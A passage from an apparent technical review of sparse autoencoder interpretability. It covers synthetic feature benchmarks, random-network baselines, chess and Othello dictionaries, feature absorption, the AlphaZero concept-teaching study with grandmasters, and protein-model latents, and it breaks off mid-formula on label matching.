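The test is harder than a real model in one way, because its features overlap more. With 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, a feature typically has a cosine of about 0.36 with its nearest neighbor. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) calculates that in 6,000 dimensions this figure would stay below 0.1 even with ten trillion random directions. But the test is easier in another way, because its planted features occur independently of one another, unlike those in a real model.

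SynthSAEBench is a larger benchmark of the same kind, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Some features tend to occur together, and 10,880 features belong to trees, where a specific feature can be present only if a more general one is, as with "golden retriever" and "dog". The autoencoders have only 4,096 latents, because real autoencoders probably also have fewer latents than the model has features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso scored each latent on how well it detected the feature closest to its direction. The best design, Matryoshka, reached an average F1 of about 0.88. *Linear probes*, simple classifiers trained on the raw activations and the right answers, averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features.

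The 0.88 measures how accurately latents detect the features they match. It excludes features that have no latent, and with 4,096 latents there must be at least 12,288 such features. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), which uses the same data, assumes that the missing features are the rarer ones.

The two teams disagree about which design is best. When Korznikov and colleagues ran their autoencoders on SynthSAEBench, Matryoshka matched the planted directions worse than BatchTopK and JumpReLU did. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, who had tuned the training for this data, found that Matryoshka did better than both at most settings. The tuning probably accounts for much of the difference. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe another 2026 experiment, with 128 planted features, in which TopK recovered 98.4% of them when it kept 20 latents per activation and 23.4% when it kept 50. A design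 meant to cover a range of activation frequencies recovered every feature when that range was right and 3.9% when it was wrong. Recovery in these tests depended heavily on the settings, and nobody knows the right settings for concepts that people haven't found.

Better reconstruction doesn't guarantee a better match to the true features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also tested Matching Pursuit, which picks latents one at a time, each to fit what the earlier ones left unexplained. It explained the most variance but matched the features poorly. When they packed the features more tightly, it explained even more variance and matched the features even less well.

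These benchmarks also don't test the rarest concepts. The rarest feature in SynthSAEBench is designed to occur about once in 2,000 activations, and the rarest in the other test once in 316,000. Both are far more common than the concepts at the limit of the largest Sonnet dictionary, which occurred about once in 12 million tokens.

### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on activations from a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, but fixed some of the autoencoders' parts at random values. If the usual measures of quality depend on finding the model's real features, these autoencoders should score much worse than fully trained ones. The table gives results for BatchTopK at an $L_0$ of 160.

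| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Classification by one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions stay near random starting values | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions entirely random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Classification here means picking the most useful latent for a task such as recognizing a text's sentiment or topic, where random guessing scores 0.5. Causal editing means swapping latent values between two words. A good edit might change the country the model gives for Paris to Japan without changing the language it gives for Parisians.

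Label scores hardly changed either. GPT-4o-mini labeled 200 latents from each autoencoder and then judged 100 passages per latent, half of which activate it. Accuracy averaged 0.90 for the fully trained autoencoder and 0.88 for the one whose directions stayed near their random starting values.

Korznikov and colleagues slightly overstate their results when they conclude that their baselines match trained autoencoders. Across models and layers, the fully trained autoencoders explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, and were significantly better at classification in 21 of 30 and at editing in 20 of 30. The baselines with random or nearly random directions are also less random than they sound, because their encoders are trained without constraint. The encoder determines when a latent fires, which is what an ordinary label describes.

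A random encoder is the stricter test for labels because it largely fixes in advance what each latent responds to. About 30% of its latents still scored above 0.7. Similarly, annotators in the study by Bolukbasi and colleagues saw patterns in random directions.

### What dictionaries recover from chess and Othello

Artificial activations are only as realistic as their designers' assumptions. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) instead uses activations from two small language models, one trained on 16 million human chess games and the other on 20 million games of random legal Othello moves. The models receive only lists of moves, but linear probes can read the position of almost every piece from their activations. The researchers therefore know that the models represent the board, and can check whether a sparse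 autoencoder's features do too.

They trained more than 500 autoencoders for each game and scored them in two ways. For *coverage*, they found the single latent that best detects each possible fact about the board, such as "there is a knight on f3", and averaged the F1 scores. Chess has 768 such facts, one for each type of piece on each square. For *reconstruction*, they used 1,000 games to find latents that are at least 95% precise for some fact, then used those latents together to predict the boards of 1,000 other games.

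| | Chess, coverage | Chess, reconstruction | Othello, coverage | Othello, reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best autoencoder | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Best autoencoder, model with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Linear probe | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The dictionary captures most of the board, but seldom with one latent per piece. Many latents detect a combination, such as a white pawn on e4 with a white knight on f3. A search for a separate latent for each fact would therefore find only about half the board, while groups of latents recover most of it. Some information does seem to be lost, since even groups recover less than the probes do, especially in chess. A different rule for combining latents might narrow the gap.

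Karvonen and colleagues also tested properties that matter for strategy. In a *fork*, one piece attacks two valuable pieces at once. In a *pin*, a piece cannot move without exposing its king. *En passant* is a pawn capture that is legal only immediately after an opposing pawn moves two squares.

| Property | Linear probe | Precise latents together | Best single latent | Best single latent, random weights |
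|---|---|---|---|---|
| The player is in check | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| En passant is legal | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| The player can give check | 0.93 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Fork | 0.68 | 0.13 | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| Pin | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

The dictionary has an excellent latent for en passant, even though the capture is rarely possible, so how often a property occurs doesn't fully determine whether it gets a good latent. The failure on "can give check" is more telling, because a linear probe can read this property from the model. The best single latent scores only 0.54, hardly more than in a model with random weights. (A latent that always fired would score 0.52 on any property that is true in 35% of positions.) The results for forks and pins are harder to interpret because the probes also did badly. The model may not represent forks and pins linearly, or at all.

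These are all ordinary chess ideas. A dictionary can evidently fail to isolate a concept that people have named and that the model represents, so a missing latent is weaker evidence that the concept is unfamiliar to people. The exact numbers deserve some caution, because the table that lists the strategic properties also gives lower scores for the chess board, 0.41 for coverage and 0.67 for reconstruction.

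The properties are familiar because Karvonen and colleagues chose them from their own knowledge of chess and earlier work on AlphaZero. They acknowledge that the list may leave out relevant concepts. A latent for a strategic idea outside the list would not affect the scores. These models are also unlikely to contain superhuman ideas, since one learned to predict human moves and the other to predict random ones.

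One latent shows how the standard names of squares can obscure a simple rule. It fires when a knight is on e2 or e7, which looks like an arbitrary pair of squares. Karvonen and colleagues think it may detect an opponent's knight on the e-file, one square in front of the opponent's back rank. That square is e7 when White is to move and e2 when Black is. If so, the label "knight on e2 or e7" would fit the latent's strongest examples but miss the rule, and would wrongly include the player's own knights.

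Results from board games may not carry over to language. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) reports that features in an Othello model are far denser than those in language models. In some of the Othello model's later components, the number of active latents came close to the model's 128 dimensions. Sparse autoencoders rely on few features being active at once, so they may work unusually poorly on such models.

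### A latent that misses the word "short"

English spelling provides known answers for tests on real language models. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) gave Gemma 2 2B prompts like "dog has the first letter:" and looked for latents that track first letters. One latent seemed to mean "starts with S". It had an F1 of 0.81 and fired on most words that start with S, but not on "short", even though the model can spell the word and a probe detects its first letter. A latent for the word "short" fired instead.

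Chanin and colleagues call this *absorption*. It follows from the sparsity penalty whenever a specific feature occurs only together with a more general one. Let $f_0$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $f_1$ the direction for "short", perpendicular and of length 1. If both features have strength 1, the activation for "short" is

$$x = f_0 + f_1.$$

Two separate latents, each with a value of 1, can rebuild the activation $f_0 + f_1$. A single latent with the direction $(f_0 + f_1)/\sqrt{2}$ and a value of $\sqrt{2}$ also rebuilds it exactly. Using the single latent reduces an $L_0$ penalty from $2\lambda$ to $\lambda$, and a penalty on absolute values from $2\lambda$ to about $1.41\lambda$. Training can therefore lower the loss by merging the general direction into the specific latent and turning off the general latent when both features are present.

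The researchers confirmed this with four planted features in 50 dimensions. An autoencoder recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently. The researchers then made one feature occur only together with another. The more general feature's latent stopped firing when both were present, and the more specific feature's latent took on a direction that combined both features.

In Gemma, the "short" latent's direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with the direction for "starts with S". This was about a fifth of the main latent's cosine, but the "short" latent was about five times as active on that word, so it contributed a similar amount. Turning it off made the model much less likely to give the right letter. After the researchers removed only the "starts with S" part of its direction, turning it off no longer had a significant effect, so the model was using the absorbed part.

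Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and changing the size or sparsity did not eliminate it. Dictionaries with a low $L_0$ tended to have first-letter latents that were precise but missed many words, while those with a high $L_0$ tended to have latents that caught more words but were less precise, and none identified first letters as well as the probes did.

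Both labels in this example are misleading. The label "starts with S" has exceptions that nobody would notice from the passages where its latent fires, and the label "short" leaves out part of what its latent contributes. But the missing information is entirely ordinary. Absorption may also explain some of the gaps that Anthropic found in its latents for brain sciences and tourist attractions. Before taking an exception to a label as evidence of a concept that only the model has, researchers should check whether a more specific latent fires there and supplies the missing direction.

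The same mechanism could still hide an unfamiliar concept. Suppose a chess model represents a general concept that people lack, and this concept is always present in several familiar kinds of position. The latents for those kinds of position could each absorb part of it. Their labels would then accurately describe when they fire, and the reconstruction error could be close to zero, but no latent would represent the new concept. Neither the omission claim nor the mislabeling claim neatly describes this case, because the concept would be spread across latents with accurate labels. Nobody has shown that this happens with an unfamiliar concept.

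The standard test for absorption can't detect it when no one has identified the absorbed property, because the test needs a probe trained on labeled examples of that property. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), for instance, counts full absorption when a letter's main latents are all inactive and another latent supplies at least 40% of the activation's component along the probe's direction.

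### Networks that have learned nothing

A network with random weights has learned no concepts, so labels for its latents cannot describe learned concepts. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared trained models with several random versions, including the model before training and one with weights redrawn at random to have the same mean and variance as the trained weights. As a control, they fed a trained model fresh noise in place of each word, so the same word produced a different input each time it appeared.

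Llama 3.1 70B labeled 100 latents from each autoencoder and judged the labels by fuzzing (checking whether marked tokens fit the label). In the largest model, the score curves for the trained and random versions overlapped across layers, while the control stayed near chance. In the smallest models, the random versions scored noticeably lower than the trained one. The random versions also tended to be closer to the trained model than to the control on reconstruction measures.

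The likely reason is that a random network still turns the same word into a similar activation. Latents can then pick out words, and a label naming a word is easy to write and check. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens and found a difference that the scores did not reflect. In the random networks, latents mostly responded to one or a few tokens at every layer, whereas in the trained models they became less tied to particular tokens in later layers.

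Heap and colleagues recommend treating the usual scores as useful but insufficient, running random baselines routinely, and measuring how abstract a latent is. They don't deny that some latents in trained models reflect learned computation.

Other results limit this finding. Heap and colleagues note that in earlier work at Anthropic, label scores clearly separated trained one-layer models from random ones. The chess and Othello dictionaries of Karvonen and colleagues also did far worse on random networks, though by a measure based on the true board instead of labels. Heap and colleagues suggest that this is because words already carry much of the meaning in language, and rare words tend to stand for rare ideas. A list of chess moves, by contrast, has no single token that means "fork".

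Comparison with a random network is therefore a useful filter in the search for machine-only concepts. If a latent has a close counterpart in the random version of the model, it probably reflects the text rather than anything the model has learned. The filter removes many such latents, but it doesn't show whether the remaining ones represent something new.

### Different runs find different latents

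Korznikov and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Paulo and Belrose titled *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. Delisle and Tan's comparison of training runs also suggests this. These results are evidence that a dictionary does not simply list a model's features, since two autoencoders trained on the same data should then produce nearly the same list.

The tests with planted features suggest why. Korznikov and colleagues point out that earlier mathematical work found the underlying problem computationally intractable in general, and that it does not always have a unique solution. Many dictionaries can rebuild the same activations about equally well, and the random starting values influence which one training reaches. The researchers also tracked an autoencoder as it trained on Gemma and found that it explained 80% of the variance after only 5% of the steps,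 when most latents still pointed close to their random starting directions.

Searching several dictionaries helps a lot with borderline concepts and much less with those that rarely get a latent. If a concept has an even chance of getting a latent in each run, and the runs are independent, at least one of five dictionaries will include it 97% of the time. If the chance is only 5%, that figure falls to 23%. Lamsiyah and colleagues warn that recurrence doesn't guarantee meaning, since several runs can share the same artifact.

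### Planting a concept that the labeler doesn't know

None of these tests planted a concept that was unfamiliar to the labeler. The features planted in the artificial activations are random directions with no text to describe. The board properties and first letters are familiar, and a network with random weights has no learned concepts to mislabel. The tests therefore show that dictionaries miss rare features, split or merge common ones, and receive plausible labels too easily, but not that any of this happens more often to concepts that people lack.

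A direct test seems feasible. Researchers could invent a rule that no chess player uses, such as "a bishop and a knight are the same distance from the enemy king", and train a small model on games in which the best move depends on it. The training games would also include a familiar idea that comes up as often and affects play as strongly, so that rarity could not explain a difference. Researchers would first use probes to confirm that the model represents both. If the dictionary had latents for the familiar idea but not for the invented rule, that would support the omission claim. If it had latents for both, but a describer unfamiliar with the rule labeled the rule's latent as a familiar idea and that label got a high detection score, that would support the mislabeling claim.

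## Teaching grandmasters concepts taken from AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without human games, and became stronger than any person. If a network like this has concepts that people lack, it might be possible to extract one and teach it to a very good player. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried this with four grandmasters. They released a preprint in 2023 and published the final version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, in 2025.

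The study used no sparse autoencoder, and nobody labeled the concepts before the grandmasters saw them, so it can't show what a dictionary leaves out. But it offers some examples of what a machine-only concept might look like, which help in judging whether a dictionary or a labeler would miss one.

### Finding a concept without naming it

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. Given a chess position, the network suggests moves and estimates who is winning. The search uses both to explore possible continuations, and ends with one preferred line of play and many worse ones. If AlphaZero prefers a line for some general reason, the network's activations along it should differ consistently from those along the worse lines.

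Let $z_t^+$ be the activation after $t$ moves of the preferred line, and $z_{t,j}^-$ the activation at the same depth in a worse line that branches off at move $j$. Schut and colleagues look for the vector $v$ that solves

$$\min_v \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad v^\top z_t^+ \ge v^\top z_{t,j}^- \quad \text{for all } t \le T,\; j \le \tilde{T}.$$

Here $T$ is the length of the line and $\tilde{T}$ is the latest branching point, usually five moves before the end. For plans that work by preventing something, the inequality is reversed. The norm $\lVert v \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values in $v$, so minimizing it favors vectors that use few neurons. In practice the constraints need a small margin, because otherwise $v = 0$ would satisfy all of them.

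Suppose a layer has three neurons, and subtracting the worse activation from the preferred one gives $(2, 1, 0)$, $(2, -1, 1)$ and $(2, 0, -1)$ in three comparisons. With a margin of 1, each difference must have a dot product of at least 1 with $v$. Adding the three constraints gives $6v_1 \ge 3$, so $v_1$ must be at least 0.5. The smallest vector that satisfies all three is $(0.5, 0, 0)$, which gives weight only to the first neuron, the only one that is higher in the preferred line in every comparison.

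A layer of AlphaZero has as many as 16,384 neurons, and the lines from one starting position place far fewer constraints on the vector. Some vector will therefore nearly always separate the preferred line from the others, even if the difference means nothing in any other position. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that many of their vectors apply to a single position or represent ideas that people already know, so the case for concepts found only in the machine depends heavily on how they filtered the candidates.

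To decide which layers to search, they ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from grandmasters' games through the network, then counted the independent directions that each set of activations spanned. In the 19th layer, AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 directions and the human games 7,857. AlphaZero's games also spanned more directions in the layer that chooses moves, though the gap was smaller, so they searched these two layers. The raw board positions showed no such gap, so greater variety on the board doesn't obviously explain it. However, the count weights faint and important directions equally, and the 5% difference in the 19th layer could come from many small effects.

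### How the candidates were narrowed down

The search began with positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 points apart on chess's Elo rating scale, preferred different moves. By the standard formula, the stronger version should score about 0.61 points per game against the weaker (a win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5), though the preprint by Schut and colleagues gives 0.68. The preprint lists 3,974 source positions. The two versions differ by something AlphaZero learned late in training, which is therefore likely to be complex. People could still know it already, since a program that teaches itself may learn a textbook idea late.

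The researchers next filtered the candidates for *teachability*. For each candidate, they collected *prototypes*, other positions where the same vector separates AlphaZero's preferred line from a worse one. They then looked for a student, an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of these positions. They trained the student on some of the prototypes to match the final version's move probabilities and tested it on the rest. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates, which the journal version attributes to the requirement that the student disagree with the final version so often.

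After fifty passes through a small set of the remaining prototypes, students reached a level that had taken AlphaZero between 10,000 and 250,000 training steps of self-play. Other students, trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, improved much less on the concept's test positions. They also improved less on random test positions, which is harder to explain if each set of prototypes teaches one particular concept. The prototypes seem to be better teaching material in general, perhaps because the choice of move matters a lot in those positions.

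The last filter was a *novelty score*. The researchers took AlphaZero's activations on its own games and on grandmasters' games, and computed a set of perpendicular directions for each, $u_i^a$ and $u_i^h$. The score compares how well $k$ directions from each set can rebuild the concept vector:

$$\text{novelty}(v) = \min_{\beta}\Big\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \beta_i\,u_i^h \Big\rVert_2^2 \;-\; \min_{\gamma}\Big\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \gamma_i\,u_i^a \Big\rVert_2^2.$$

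If $v = (0.6, 0.8)$, the human games supply only the direction $(1, 0)$, and AlphaZero's games supply only $(0, 1)$, then the first term is 0.64 and the second is 0.36. The score is 0.28, so AlphaZero's games account for the concept better. A candidate had to score above zero for every $k$ the researchers tried. This requirement removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates, so about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates passed both filters.

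The novelty score needs no labels, which suits a search for concepts without names. But both sets of directions come from AlphaZero's network, so the score measures how much the positions in grandmasters' games bring out a direction in AlphaZero. This is only indirect evidence of what grandmasters know. A player may understand an idea well but rarely use it because good opponents prevent it. The vectors also come from lines that AlphaZero explored itself, which probably makes them easier to rebuild from its own games. Scoring vectors found by the same procedure for textbook ideas would show the size of this effect.

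### The test with four grandmasters

The four grandmasters were all in the top 0.004% of internationally ranked players and included former and current world champions. In the first phase, each solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. In the second, they studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations. In the third, they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Each saw 36 to 48 puzzles, counting the repeats in the second phase. They received no names or descriptions for the concepts, and no two grandmasters had the same set.

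| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

The journal version gives the fourth grandmaster's gain as 6 percentage points, which corresponds to 7 of 16, or 44%, but the counts in its table give a gain of 9 points. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

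### A bishop detour and a risky pawn

One grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for one concept before being taught it and two of four afterward. In one of the puzzles for that concept, White has to decide where to put a bishop. The grandmaster chose a sensible central square, following the usual advice to bring pieces into play and control the center. AlphaZero first moves the bishop further forward, which provokes Black into pushing a pawn to drive it away, and then retreats it to the square the grandmaster chose.

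In the detour, each side makes one extra move, and Black's pushes a pawn that had been helping to shield the Black king. In AlphaZero's main line, White later gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop. By the usual count this is a bad trade, because a queen is worth 9 points and the other two pieces 6 together. White still comes out better, but would be lost if the pawn were on its original square.

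In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move that prepares to advance and sacrifice a pawn next to White's king. Players normally leave such pawns unmoved to protect the king. Here the advance gains space and opens lines at a bad moment for Black. The grandmaster called the queen move useful but the pawn advance "not natural".

Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using tactics against an opponent's weaknesses to reach long-term and preventive goals, often by improving piece placement. They admit it may not be clear what the puzzles have in common. Strong players know each element, including provoking a weakness, sacrificing material and gaining space, but their combined use in these positions surprised the grandmaster.

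The preprint also describes a concept that a grandmaster did not learn, which it relates to *king safety*. A king is safe when its own pieces and pawns shield it and few enemy pieces can reach it. This is one of the first ideas players learn, so the grandmaster almost certainly knew it already. If AlphaZero adds anything to the idea, four examples did not convey it. The vector might also be noise, or the new puzzles might have been harder.

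Another puzzle in the journal version shows why examples may not be enough. White's strongest pieces are lined up against an exposed Black king, and most players would capture with a rook and press the attack. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to the first row and slowly regroups on the other side of the board. This relieves the pressure on the king and gives Black time to respond, but according to AlphaZero's analysis, it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. A student who sees only the moves has to work out which feature of the position makes the attack fail, and four such positions may fit many different rules.

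### Did the grandmasters learn these concepts?

Together, the four grandmasters solved 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) before teaching and 24 of 51 (47%) after. The journal version reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain about seven standard errors above zero. That standard error doesn't fit the published breakdown. If the 13 per-concept changes add up to 11 puzzles, with eight rises, three ties and two falls, the usual formula gives a standard error of at least 0.32, which puts the average gain at most about 2.7 standard errors above zero. A cruder test leaves out the ties and counts only the direction of the other ten changes. If rises and falls were equally likely, eight or more of the ten would be rises about 5% of the time.

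Some improvement is therefore likely, but four puzzles before and four after are too few to show that anyone learned a particular concept. Suppose teaching had no effect and every puzzle had a 36% chance of being solved, the average across both phases. The score on a given concept would still rise 36% of the time. A result like the one for the bishop concept, with none solved before and at least two after, would occur about 8% of the time, so we would expect one such case among 13 concepts.

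Even if the overall improvement is real, the grandmasters may have learned something more general than the concepts. Schut and colleagues suggest that the second phase may have primed the players to look for complicated, counterintuitive moves. After a dozen puzzles in which the natural move was wrong, a player has good reason to distrust it in the next one. The researchers think grandmasters are less susceptible to this priming because they routinely look for such moves, but the size of the effect is unclear.

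The human study had no control condition, which would have helped to separate these explanations. The researchers had one for the student networks, some of which trained on random positions. They could have taught a grandmaster one concept and tested him or her on another. If scores rose as much as they did for the taught concept, priming or practice would be the better explanation. This is a serious possibility because training the student networks on a concept's prototypes also improved their play in unrelated positions.

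Another weakness of the scoring is that it counted only AlphaZero's move as correct. AlphaZero is a far better judge than any available person, and the researchers ignored pairs of lines with similar evaluations when they looked for concepts. But many of these positions are so finely balanced that a version of AlphaZero only 75 points weaker preferred a different move. A grandmaster who found a nearly equal move would have scored nothing. The test therefore measured agreement with AlphaZero, not whether the players went on to win more games.

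Randomly dividing the puzzles between the phases at least removes any systematic difference in difficulty. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and say that statistical conclusions would need a larger one. A larger study will be hard to arrange because the test requires people at the frontier of chess knowledge, and there are very few of them.

The grandmasters' comments may be the better evidence of novelty, since few people know chess better. They called the ideas "clever" and "something new", and one said that an idea was hard to spot even after seeing the solution. But they were commenting on individual moves and plans, and a player can find a move new even if no single concept explains it.

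### How "space" could have hidden a new idea

Schut and colleagues tried to interpret their vectors by building a graph that links them to concepts with established names. The bishop concept has a positive link to "space" and a negative link from it. They suggest that the plan increases a player's space and is easiest to carry out when the player starts with little. Other links connect the concept to "recapture".

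If a dictionary had a latent for this concept, a describer who saw the strongest examples would probably write something like "gaining space" or "preparing a sacrifice". Either label would fit many of the positions and might score well on detection, but it would not help a player find the bishop detour, because any strong player already knows both ideas and the grandmaster still missed the move. The mislabeling claim describes this kind of case, although the label here is hypothetical.

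The graph is weak evidence of what a concept means. According to the preprint, it contains 29% of all possible links, so a link to "space" doesn't distinguish one concept from many others. An earlier study, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, also showed that the network's activations predict many human chess concepts accurately, even though it was trained without human games. Almost anything AlphaZero represents will probably correlate with some of those concepts.

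Schut and colleagues argue that any description in natural language will resemble existing concepts, because words are tied to ideas people already have, and that a truly new concept may need a new term. If they are right, a familiar label doesn't show whether a concept is known or new.

The bishop concept may also be a new combination of familiar concepts rather than a single thing that a latent could represent. Schut and colleagues conjecture that people develop fixed expectations about which ideas apply in which positions, and that AlphaZero links positions to ideas more flexibly. On this view, the new knowledge is when to use familiar concepts, and neither the omission claim nor the mislabeling claim covers that case.

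The concepts that passed the filters correspond to directions in activation space, as latents do, which is mildly encouraging for sparse autoencoders. But the method can find only directions, so its success doesn't show how many valuable concepts have another form. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overlooked nonlinear ones. Their vector $v$ is also a way of reading an activation, much like a linear probe. The best direction for detecting something can differ from the direction the network uses to represent it, as the overlapping features of a language model illustrate, so a good latent need not point along $v$.

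The teachability filter also favors concepts that another player can pick up from examples. This is reasonable for people who hope to learn from a machine, since a concept nobody can learn has little immediate use. But the filter may discard the most unfamiliar concepts along with the noise, which would be a problem for anyone who wants to know what the machine has learned.

### Sparse dictionaries for strong chess and Go networks

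AlphaZero's code and games are proprietary, so outside researchers usually study Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same design. Karvonen and colleagues used much weaker chess and Othello models, mainly to test whether dictionaries recover the state of the board.

The closest link to Schut's method is *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, which trains a dictionary on pairs of positions from Leela, one from a preferred line and one from a worse line that starts at the same point. The dictionary has two groups of latents. The values $c$ should capture what the two lines share, and the values $d$ what distinguishes them, so the loss includes the term

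$$\lVert c^+ - c^- \rVert_1 + \lVert d^+ \odot d^- \rVert_1,$$

where $+$ marks the preferred line, $-$ the worse one, and $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The first part penalizes any difference between the shared latents. The second penalizes a distinguishing latent for being active in both lines.

A classifier that used all the latents to tell preferred lines from worse ones reached an F1 of only 0.58. The F1 was 0.57 with the distinguishing latents alone and 0.54 with the shared ones alone, although the text says the shared ones did better. If the dictionary had isolated AlphaZero-style reasons for preferring a line, its distinguishing latents should have done much better than the shared ones. But a single classifier for every position is a demanding test, since each concept matters in only some positions.

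The paper illustrates hand-picked latents that seem to detect threats by a rook and the protection of pieces. It presents its findings as new strategic concepts, but both of these are old ideas in chess. The interpretations are based on the boards that activated the latents most. They may be correct, but this method would probably produce the same interpretations even if the latents detected something else.

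Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, studied a newer version of Leela that plays at grandmaster level without search. They replaced its components with transcoders and a similar sparse version of attention. They interpreted selected latents by looking at the squares where each was most active, wrote a rule for each interpretation in standard chess terms, and checked the rule against the latent's activity.

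| Interpretation | Firings that the rule covers | Rule's cases where the latent fires |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent's knight | 100% | 100% |
| Own pawn can capture a piece | 97.0% | 86.6% |
| A check that forces the loss of a rook or queen | 71.5% | 11.6% |
| Opponent's queen threatens checkmate | 67.0% | 10.0% |

The simple interpretations fit almost perfectly and the tactical ones much less well. Lin and colleagues attribute the low figures in the last column to splitting. Under this plausible explanation, each latent responds to something more specific than its name. About a third of the checkmate latent's firings also fall outside its rule. Some may be ordinary threats that take two moves instead of one, but a search for mislabeled concepts in a strong chess network could start with exceptions like these.

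Three players also rated how consistent each latent's activity looked, on a scale from 1 to 5. Transcoder latents averaged 4.15 and single neurons 2.05. The players had Elo ratings of over 2100, over 2000 and over 1000, while the grandmaster title requires 2500. If a latent tracks an idea that surprises world champions, players at this level may well see its activity as inconsistent.

An unfamiliar latent may also reflect a mistake. In one position that Lin and colleagues examined, White can give checkmate at once, but the network gave this move a probability of only 28.8% and gave a different check 35.8%. They traced the error to latents that overweighted one pawn's defensive role. A search for concepts that only the machine has would also find such errors, so researchers would need to check that a concept leads to better moves, as the teachability test tries to do.

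*Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game* (2023) uses a different kind of sparse description to help people learn from KataGo, a Go program that has beaten top human players. It breaks down the network's estimate of who is winning into contributions from combinations of stones. Relatively few combinations mattered, but most of those involved many stones, so sparseness alone didn't make the explanation simple enough for a person to use.

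The training games could determine whether a dictionary contains the kind of concept that Schut and colleagues looked for. Lin and colleagues trained on 800 million tokens (about 12.5 million positions, at 64 squares each) from games that people played on Lichess. The novelty score selects for concepts that AlphaZero's games capture better than human games do, so such concepts may be too rare or weak in this data to get a latent. Games that Leela plays against itself would be a better source.

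Schut and colleagues published the puzzles they gave the grandmasters, so a follow-up is possible without access to AlphaZero. Researchers could train dictionaries on Leela's own games and keep the puzzles where Leela agrees with AlphaZero's move. They could then test whether a few latents separate the preferred lines from the worse ones as well as a vector fitted to the raw activations. If the vector did clearly better, that would support the omission claim. If a few latents did equally well, describers could label them, and strong players could try to solve new puzzles with the help of either the labels or the example positions. If only the examples helped, that would be evidence that the labels leave out something worth learning.

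## Case reports from models of DNA, proteins and disease

Nobody can read a protein or a stretch of DNA the way a grandmaster can look at a chess position and judge what AlphaZero might have found in it. *AI for Biologists* (2026) compares learning biology from sequence data to deciphering an extinct language, where no living speaker can confirm the grammar. Models of biological sequences are therefore the closest test, outside games, of whether a sparse autoencoder finds concepts that people lack.

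Researchers usually can't name a latent by reading the sequences that activate it, so they look those sequences up in databases of earlier findings or ask a language model that has learned from the same literature.

### Matching latents to a protein database

A protein is a chain of amino acids, each called a *residue*. ESM-2, a family of protein language models, treats residues as tokens and learns to predict hidden ones from the rest. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained sparse autoencoders, each with 10,240 latents, on all six layers of a small ESM-2 model with 8 million parameters.

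Simon and Zou compared the latents with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database of reviewed proteins that marks features such as binding sites and zinc fingers on individual residues. A latent matched a concept if its F1 for that concept exceeded 0.5 on two separate sets of 25,000 proteins. In the best layer, 2,548 latents (a quarter) matched at least one concept, and they covered at most 143 concepts. No layer had more than 46 matching neurons. When they shuffled the model's weights, hundreds of latents still tracked single amino acids, but none matched a biological concept. The matches therefore reflect something the model learned, unlike many of the labels that Heap and colleagues tested.

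In each layer, at least 290 of the 433 named concepts had no matching latent. Larger models seem to do better. Anthropic's notes of July 2025, an informal review of five such projects, cite 49% coverage of Swiss-Prot concepts for a model with 3 billion parameters. Some of the missing concepts may be absent from ESM-2 itself, which the comparisons with neurons and shuffled weights can't rule out. As with the chess dictionaries, a missing latent is weak evidence for the omission claim because so many familiar concepts lack one.

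### Why matching is a streetlight by design

Matching gives latent $f$ the name

$$\text{label}(f) = \arg\max_{c \,\in\, C}\; F_1(f, c),$$

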